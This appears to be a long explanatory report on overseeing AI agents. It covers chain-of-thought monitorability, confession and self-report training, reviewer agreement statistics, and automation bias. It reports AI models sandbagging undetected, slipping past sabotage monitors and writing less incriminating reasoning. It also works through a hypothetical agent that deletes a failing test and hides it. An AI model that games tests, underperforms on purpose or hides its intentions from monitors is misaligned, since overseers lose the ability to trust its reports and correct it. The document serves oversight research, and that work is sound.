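These percentages are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in the earlier one, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The results also depend on how acknowledgements are counted. Young's main figures come from a single AI judge. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges, gave 82.6% overall and raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Nobody checked either method against human labels. The experiments show that models often leave out a cause, but an overseer can't apply these rates to a different model doing different work.

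Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the admission. A simpler explanation is that multiple-choice answers are short and nobody asked for sources. Either way, a reviewer who reads only an agent's final report will miss much of what the reasoning contains.

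Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to counting every omitted cue as unfaithfulness, because a model's computation is spread over many parts at once and any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts flagged by the cue test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned cues far more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it is of limited help to an overseer. Whether the text is called unfaithful or incomplete, if it omits the comment about the lead engineer, the overseer still lacks the information they needed.

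Planted cues are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no cues added. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and supports it with contradictory arguments. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Explaining a decision and spotting trouble

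Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that a chain of thought is not an explanation. For an explanation, they require the stated steps to be sound, the conclusion to depend on them, and the account to include every cause that mattered. In one kind of failure, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is right, but the model can't have reached it by the steps it wrote. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

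Korbak and colleagues agree that the text is incomplete but recommend monitoring it anyway. The two papers share an author, Yoshua Bengio, and their main claims are compatible. An explanation has to contain the real causes of a decision, while a monitor (an automated system that scans the text for signs of trouble) only needs those signs to appear often enough to be worth looking for. Reasoning that mentions a bad intention in half of the bad runs would be a poor explanation of any single run, but it would still let someone catch half of them.

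An overseer can therefore use reasoning text to notice runs that need attention and to choose what to test, but it is much weaker evidence for deciding between rival readings. Barez and colleagues demand that the conclusion depend on the steps, and an engineer running an open model can check this by reversing a stated step and letting the run continue. If the model still reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion didn't depend on that step.

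Judging a model's reasoning text also requires understanding the subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had AI models look for security flaws in code and then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Across three analysed models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The flaw didn't exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but two human reviews rejected it. Anyone who knew how those functions work could see the error without knowing whether the text matched the model's internal computation.

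Li and colleagues warn against treating different kinds of text as interchangeable. A summary may drop a model's hesitations and changes of mind, or make its reasoning look tidier than it was. This affects most organisations that buy AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues vendors' documentation as of May 2026, records that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw text. Anthropic offered several display settings, but some of its models, including Fable and Mythos, left the reasoning out by default. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had raw reasoning text, which an ordinary customer often can't get.

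### Less revealing reasoning in 2026

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, and developers' own reports now suggest that it is shrinking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as saying that monitorability was "significantly lower" across most lengths of output, even in tests that gave the monitor the full context.

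OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags relied even partly on reasoning text, a model that writes less incriminating text would receive fewer of them without behaving any better. In a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring.

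Astra may depend less on written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning before the next word. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. A looped design directly weakens Korbak and colleagues' first reason, which depends on information passing through a fixed number of layers before each word.

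Training can also make a model's reasoning text less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds flawed rewards to the suspected causes, which already included pressure from monitors during training and the accidental use of reasoning text in grading. A reward for passing tests might therefore both teach an agent to delete the tests and make its reasoning less likely to reveal that it does so.

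Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" while still describing its reasoning as legible and informative. They want developers to publish five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and key facts about the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning adds to what a monitor could learn from actions alone. Each of the three companies has published some of these, but not all five. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

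An overseer would most like to know whether reading the reasoning helps, and this question is easy to overlook. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly distinguished cases where a cue had changed a model's answer from cases where it hadn't. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

### Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct

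If reasoning text becomes less revealing, developers can try to train a different source of information. OpenAI published a method called confessions in December 2025, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains it and adds later results. After the model finishes a task, it is told to write a report that lists what a good answer had to achieve, assesses whether its answer achieved each item, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. An AI judge scores the report for honesty alone. The score doesn't change the reward for the original task, so a model that cheated keeps what it gained by cheating and can earn a second reward by admitting it.

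The model could learn to fool this judge as well, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. If a false denial gets past the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as long as the judge recognises it more than half the time. Admissions are also easy to check, because the model can point to the line where it cheated and the judge has to verify only that. The argument gets weaker as denials get more convincing, though. If the judge would miss a subtle fault 95% of the time, an admission has to succeed more than 95% of the time to earn more than a denial.

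They tested the idea on tasks that required a set number of words in each sentence, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at noticing wrong counts in the answers. The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose steadily and approached 100%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to cheat and to admit it at the same time. But a wrong word count is among the easiest faults to verify once someone points it out.

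Barak and colleagues also compared reports before and after training on kinds of misconduct that the training hadn't covered. When the model had behaved well, training changed its reports little, and even before training it mostly said so or didn't raise the issue. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misconduct as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, or its reports may just have become more thorough and decisive. An overseer would welcome either, but thoroughness is less reassuring if a model has a reason to lie.

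In one test, the model instead seemed to confess less often after training. The test was for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), and the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. On inspection, most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer investigating the deleted test could easily get a similar report, in which the model openly states that the test is gone but doesn't say why.

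Confessions miss some failures. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. An agent that took "make the failing test pass" to mean "get rid of the failure" might list that as its objective and mark it as achieved, so its report would be sincere but wrong. Because the format is fixed, a model may also answer honestly about the objectives in its report and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues think chain of thought is better at revealing such surprises. When they gave a monitor confessions in place of reasoning text, it often did worse at detecting the influence of cues and biases, though in some cases confessions helped. They caution that confessions were not designed for that task. However, confessions can work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

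Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool during a run, at the moment they take a covert step. The training examples, about 400 pairs for each model, came from 45 synthetic environments in which an agent had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside its official one. Lee and colleagues then tested the agents in 15 new environments and measured how often an agent completed the hidden task without filing a report. This rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never filed a report during honest work.

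The reports and an outside monitor caught different cases. The reports were most useful when each step looked normal, as when an agent kept booking flights from an expensive vendor. The monitor did as well or better when a single action, such as downloading malware, revealed the misconduct. The training also carried over to a scenario in which the agent had not been told to misbehave but found its own reason to act against an executive. These results are promising, but the models are now old and the researchers had asked for most of the misconduct. The method also depends on the agent treating its own act as covert misconduct, so, like confessions, it misses honest mistakes.

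### Weighing admissions, denials and silence

An admission can be much stronger evidence of concealment than its absence is of innocence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the agent was hiding something in 20 of every 100 suspicious deletions, that half of those agents write down a plan to hide it, and that 1% of the innocent ones write something that looks like such a plan. A written plan then raises the chance of concealment from 20% to 93%, while its absence lowers the chance only to 11%. The third and fourth rows suppose a model that writes down such plans less often, and the last row covers an agent's answer to a direct accusation.

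| What the overseer finds | How often if the agent was hiding something | How often if it wasn't | Resulting chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written plan | 50% | 1% | 93% |
| No written plan | 50% | 99% | 11% |
| A written plan, from a model that rarely writes such things | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| No written plan, from the same model | 90% | 99% | 19% |
| A "yes" to a direct accusation | 80% | 20% | 50% |

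With the less revealing model, finding nothing barely changes the initial estimate. If Astra's successors continue in the same direction, an overseer will learn less and less from clean reasoning text, although a damning passage will still be worth acting on.

The strongest evidence of this kind is an incriminating statement that the agent wrote unprompted before the act and that matches what it then did. Models have little to gain from looking guilty, and the overseer can check a specific plan against the log. Such a statement justifies suspending the agent's access and opening an investigation. The overseer still has to read the surrounding text, because the agent may have mentioned deleting the test only to reject the idea, or may have been quoting someone else.

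Admissions in a trained report come next, if someone has measured how often the model reports misconduct that didn't happen. Confessions in reply to a question rank lower, because some models readily confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they hadn't been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four of them, including making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The 20% in the table's last row is therefore plausible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific and sinister confession from a model that had none of the hidden traits under study. The wording of the question largely determined the confession's details.

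An innocent statement is much weaker evidence, because an agent would make one whether or not it had something to hide. Asking about general habits doesn't solve this problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with what they did, and found almost no correlation (0.04) when it asked them directly. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. These results suggest that an agent couldn't reliably say whether it tends to delete failing tests. An innocent statement is still better than none if it names a cause that an overseer can test.

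An agent's silence is usually the weakest evidence. The agent may have had nothing to report, may not have needed to write its reasons down, or may not have detected the failure. The vendor may also have withheld the text that contained the admission. Before drawing a conclusion from silence, an overseer should find out whether she is looking at the raw reasoning, a summary or an empty field.

The absence of a report is stronger evidence against concealment when someone has tested the agent on similar cases. After Lee and colleagues' training, GPT-4.1 reported roughly nine in ten of the hidden tasks it completed, assuming it completed them as often as before. In the invented example, no report from an agent with that reporting rate would lower the chance of concealment from 20% to about 3%. This holds only if the deletion resembles the cases in the test. The missing report is also evidence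 only about concealment, because an agent that had misread the instruction, or had learned to delete tests without treating it as misconduct, would have filed no report either.

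## Using second readers, human and machine

Suppose an overseer has read the log, the reasoning text and the agent's report, and concludes that the agent hid the deletion on purpose. She may be right, but nobody else can tell how much of her conclusion comes from the record and how much from a long shift or a bad experience with the same agent. A second reader can provide a check, as long as that person works from the same record and doesn't know what she decided.

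### Two people and one transcript

The readers need written criteria before they start. For the deleted test, a criterion might be: "Flag the run for concealment if the agent took a step that served only to make the deletion harder to notice. Leaving the deletion out of the final report is not enough." Without the second sentence, one careful reader might flag every vague report and another might flag none, because they would be answering different questions.

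Nobody can write such criteria perfectly in advance. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labelled short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The original guidelines left a lot to each annotator's judgement. Language experts then worked through examples and rewrote the guidelines, so that "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. On a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the old and new labels for the speaker's gender matched closely in Japanese and Italian but hardly at all in English and Chinese. A team reviewing agents should therefore try its criteria on a batch of old transcripts and revise the criteria before relying on them.

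Each reader then works alone and writes down a verdict, the passages that support it and what evidence would change it. They compare notes only when both have finished. Some disagreements end there, because one reader points to a log entry the other missed. If they still disagree, a third person reads the disputed passages and both sets of notes, then decides.

Adjudication can go wrong if only the reader with the inconvenient view has to defend it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its entry-level researchers. Five didn't at first choose the lowest probability option, under 50%. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about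 the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that people may feel pushed towards low-risk answers in a conversation. An adjudicator can avoid this problem by questioning both readers, and sometimes questioning a pair who agreed.

The same review is a good example of recorded dissent. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it and listed the outside evidence it had relied on instead. Recording only "agree" would have hidden this disagreement about the evidence. In the deleted-test case, the file should keep the overruled reader's verdict and reasons, because they may seem much more plausible if the agent alters a log next month. Whoever is under review also shouldn't be able to suppress the dissent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, though it didn't do so and removed nothing.

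### Cohen's kappa

One case can't show whether two readers usually agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they both read the same 100 transcripts.

| | Reader B flags | Reader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A flags** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **Reader A passes** | 8 | 78 | 86 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.88. High agreement is easy to reach here because most transcripts are uneventful, and two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. If B had passed all 100 without opening one, B would still have agreed with A on 86.

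Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A flagged 14% of transcripts at random and B flagged 18% at random, they would both flag about 2.5% (0.14 × 0.18) and both pass about 70.5% (0.86 × 0.82). Chance agreement is therefore 0.73. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reader who opened nothing would score 0. The readers here achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. The table shows the weakness more directly. Of the 22 transcripts that at least one reader flagged, both flagged only 10.

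Kappa depends on how common the flagged cases are. If each reader had flagged 50 of the 100 and they had agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76. A kappa from routine runs therefore isn't comparable with one from a batch full of suspicious runs. With a sample of only 100, the true kappa in the original example could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, by the usual approximation.

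### Agreement on a wrong answer

Kappa would still be 0.55 if both readers were wrong about all ten transcripts they flagged. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, points out that five people with the same misunderstanding will agree very consistently.

Two independent readings allow a rough estimate of how many bad transcripts both readers missed. Reader A flagged 14 transcripts and reader B flagged 18, with 10 in common, so A caught about 56% of those B flagged. If every flag was correct, and A was equally likely to catch any bad transcript, then her 14 are about 56% of all the bad transcripts, which makes about 25 in total. The readers found 22 between them, so both missed about three. But people tend to miss the same difficult cases, and if these readers did, the number missed is higher.

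Researchers who use human judgements often don't report even basic figures on agreement. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 recent conference papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. They looked for 20 details that a reader would need in order to judge or repeat the evaluation. The median paper gave seven. Only 46% reported how far the evaluators agreed, about half included the guidelines, and around 30% explained how disputes were settled, most commonly by majority vote. None of the researchers had calculated in advance how many samples they needed.

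Reporting seems to be improving, though these surveys cover different kinds of paper. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review of 135 papers, 18% of which included any analysis of agreement. *LongEval* (2023) gives a figure of 12 out of 44 papers, or 27%. Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, so their figures may be too high.

Even after three weeks of training, their coders agreed on only 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. An example paragraph later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for what seems to be the same exercise. The coders were mostly checking whether a paper mentioned something, so readers who have to decide what an agent was trying to do will probably agree less.

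### When qualified experts disagree

Training and clearer criteria don't always make experts agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored every reply on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm.

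Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and they count anything below 0.40 as poor. It was 0.269 with all the scores pooled, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters or from noise. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about replies on ADHD.

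Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. Interviews afterwards showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed about what an AI system owes a vulnerable user, and neither had overlooked anything.

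Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies. They doubt that adjudication could resolve it, because longer discussion might only make the experts conform and no test would show who was right. Their explanation is convincing for the scale about AI's limits, but less so for the others. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how closely they would have matched their own scores a week later. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but takes the stricter psychiatrist's high scores on the harm scales to mean that this expert saw more harm. If 5 meant little harm, that expert's views were less consistent than the paper claims. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole profession.

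Even the dispute about AI's limits contains a factual question. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a given reply says that it comes from an AI. Whether every reply *must* say so is a policy question that the organisation running the service should answer. Tallam similarly recommends finding out why reviewers disagree before averaging their scores or taking a vote. The same approach works for the deleted test.

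| Why the readers disagree | In the deleted-test case | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One missed something | Only one saw that the agent had edited a log | Point out the entry and let the other reader revise the verdict |
| The criteria are unclear | "Concealment" may or may not cover a vague report | Rewrite the criterion and recheck earlier cases |
| The record is incomplete | Nobody kept the agent's instructions | Find them, or leave the question open |
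| They hold different values | Both find the report vague, but only one thinks an agent must volunteer bad news | Ask whoever sets the policy, and record the dissent |

Averaging is a poor remedy for any of these, because a 4 and a 2 average to 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending cases with strong disagreement for more careful human review. That seems right for agents too, since a run on which two competent readers strongly disagree is a bad candidate for an automatic decision.

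### How good AI readers are

A second human reader doubles the cost of every case, so organisations have a reason to use a model instead. In May 2026, METR published a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse on work that required strategic judgement or understanding how an opponent would behave. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes the study's finding that agents often made "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make".

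This matters for interpretation because nobody can easily verify that a deletion was deliberate. A model can run the code it writes and try again if it fails, but it has no similar test for whether it has misjudged an agent's motive. Still, METR studied agents carrying out tasks, and an agent that plans badly might read transcripts well. The models also date from early 2026, and developers are working hard on this weakness.

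METR tested AI readers more directly by giving agents a hidden side task along with their official one, then asking another model to review their actions and flag the side task. According to the earlier edition of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, detection depended on how strong the reviewing model was relative to the agent. An organisation that upgrades its coding agents but keeps last year's monitor may therefore be weakening its oversight without noticing.

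AI readers also respond to details that should make no difference. In one experiment, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had models compare two summaries written by the same model, but labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. With ordinary prompts, showing the labels shifted 29% to 51% of the probability towards the verdict the labels favoured, depending on the model judging. A more elaborate prompt strengthened the effect in every model tested, while another reduced it. In an incident review, a file name like "suspected_sabotage" might influence an AI reader in the same way.

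Such biases affect counts as well as single verdicts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) finds that they can seriously distort estimates of how common something is, and recommends treating an AI annotator as part of the measuring instrument. A report that 3% of runs involved cheating should therefore name the model and prompt used for the count.

There is also good evidence for using models as second readers. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science, with password-protected data that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Its labels were generally of high quality, and GPT-4 is now an old model. However, quality varied a lot between tasks, even within one dataset, and the labels sometimes differed sharply from human judgement. A good result on one task doesn't show that the model can be trusted on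 another, so Pangakis and Wolken want people to label a sample for every task. The Duolingo team also found that models could catch cases its annotators had missed.

An AI reader can be better than a tired person at finding things that have already been defined, such as an edit to a test file. The evidence that it is better at interpretations no one can check is much weaker. If models become as good at these interpretations, accuracy will be a weaker reason to have people read first.

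### How a suggestion changes the reader

A common compromise is to let the model propose a verdict and ask a person to approve it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Reasonable people could disagree about which labels fit. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

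The suggestions didn't save time. In the New York data, workers without help spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt, while those with suggestions spent between 66 and 91. Part of the difference may be because workers with suggestions also had to say whether the suggestion was useful. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

This also biases the evaluation of the model. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models scored significantly higher than against labels from people who had worked alone. If a company tests its AI reader against verdicts people reached after seeing the AI's suggestions, the score partly measures how persuasive those suggestions were.

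The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, since there was no agreed right answer. The workers also weren't experts, and an experienced engineer might resist a bad suggestion about her own code. But whatever her experience, a reader who has seen the model's verdict is no longer independent, so her agreement with it adds less support than an independent reader's would.

### Critics and debate

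Developers have also tried giving human judges arguments to consider instead of a label to approve. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written code. The model found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, so their main contribution was rejecting false criticisms.

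In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI models as judges over a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

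An overseer facing a million-word transcript is in much the same position as Khan's judges. One model could argue that the agent misread the instruction and another that it hid the deletion, and each would have to cite log entries that the overseer can open. The debate might lead her to an altered log she would never have reached otherwise. It helps less if both models miss the same entry, or if the dispute is about values, since the question of what an agent ought to volunteer has no hidden answer for a debate to reveal. The models in Khan's study are also two years old. A more capable critic may find more real faults, but it may also make a false one more convincing.

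Critiques therefore seem most useful after a person has committed to an interpretation. She can then ask a model for the best evidence against it, check the passages the model cites, and record whether she changed her mind. The file then shows what she thought on her own and what the model added.

### Dividing the work

Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide which pieces of information matter and a model match them to large numbers of outputs. For agents, people would define the events that matter, such as deleting a test or editing a log, and the model would look for them in every run, much as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

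| Work | Who starts | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all runs for defined events | Machine | A person reads a random sample of the runs it passed |
| Sorting the flagged runs into groups | Machine | A person reads several from each group, including the one for leftovers |
| Interpreting a serious or unfamiliar run | Two people, each working unaided | They compare notes, then ask a model for contrary evidence |
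| Proposing further explanations and reruns | Machine, once the people have written down their readings | A person checks each against the log |
| Settling a dispute over values | The body that sets the policy | The file keeps the dissent |

Reading unaided means opening the relevant part of the transcript before seeing any AI summary, score or suggested label. On a very long run, the reader will need an AI to find that part. The AI can give her only the location, and she can read some of the transcript before and after it to see what the AI left out.

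The Duolingo team worked this way, with annotators judging each sentence before anyone considered the model's answer. Gao and colleagues then used disagreements between the model and the existing labels to choose which of roughly 195,000 texts people should read again, taking about two disputed cases for every undisputed one. A senior expert reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and audited cases at random. The random audits can catch mistakes that the model and the annotator both make, which would not show up as disagreements.

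The runs that the machine passed need a similar audit. Mei and colleagues used three models to filter papers, and the models rejected 1,729 for having no human evaluation. A check of 50 of these found that three did have one. That 6% error rate suggests that the filter wrongly discarded about 100 papers, but with only three errors in the sample, the true number could be from about 20 to 290.

At the invented company, the filter passes 9,900 of the 10,000 agent runs each day. Suppose a reviewer reads ten of the passed runs a day, chosen at random, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. If she finds nothing wrong in 300 runs over a month, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed runs are bad. This is reassuring about common failures, but 1% of a month's passed runs is nearly 3,000. To find rare and serious failures, the company would have to sample more heavily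 where agents can do the most damage, and search the passed runs again with a different model or a simple rule. It should keep those extra cases out of the monthly estimate, because they don't represent ordinary runs.

The reviewer also shouldn't know which transcripts in her queue the machine flagged. If the sampled runs arrive in a folder marked "passed", she will expect to find nothing and read them less carefully. Mixing them, unlabelled, with the flagged runs takes almost no effort and makes her an independent second reader of both.

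## What expertise and training change in a reviewer's judgement

Two readers can check each other only if at least one of them can recognise a failure. Organisations try to ensure this by choosing people who know the subject or training whoever they choose. Experiments give fairly good evidence that expertise helps, although experienced people still accept many wrong answers from a machine. The evidence on training is much weaker, mainly because most trials train all their participants and so can't show what the training changed.

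### What people add to an AI system's accuracy

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

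Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and people using the system with 69%. In experiments with the same design but pictures of birds to classify, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

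If so, oversight is hardest in the situation Lisanne Bainbridge described, where the system outperforms the staff who have to check it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of DocBot, a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases a doctor would correctly diagnose about 8 of the 10 that DocBot gets wrong, but misdiagnose about 18 of the 90 that it gets right. If she overrode DocBot whenever she disagreed, she would fix 8 errors and introduce 18. To be useful, she has to know which of her disagreements to act on, and being good at diagnosis only partly equips her to do that.

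Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers collected by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results on expertise differed from the earlier ones. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, whereas participant type made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

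Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: people may take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The averages from Vaccaro and colleagues measure the third, most demanding one. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the few errors that would kill someone, because an average over many tasks doesn't show which errors she missed.

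Medical trials show that the benefit experts get from AI depends heavily on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, by contrast, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The question in screening is narrow, and the system can answer it by pointing to something in an image. Interpreting an agent's transcript is much more like diagnosing the written cases.

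### Experience with the subject

Dratsch and co-authors tested whether experience makes radiologists less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated breast images on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested ratings were correct for all ten practice images, but the researchers made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

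| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI tool's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the images wrong. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases where the tool was right would therefore find almost no benefit from experience.

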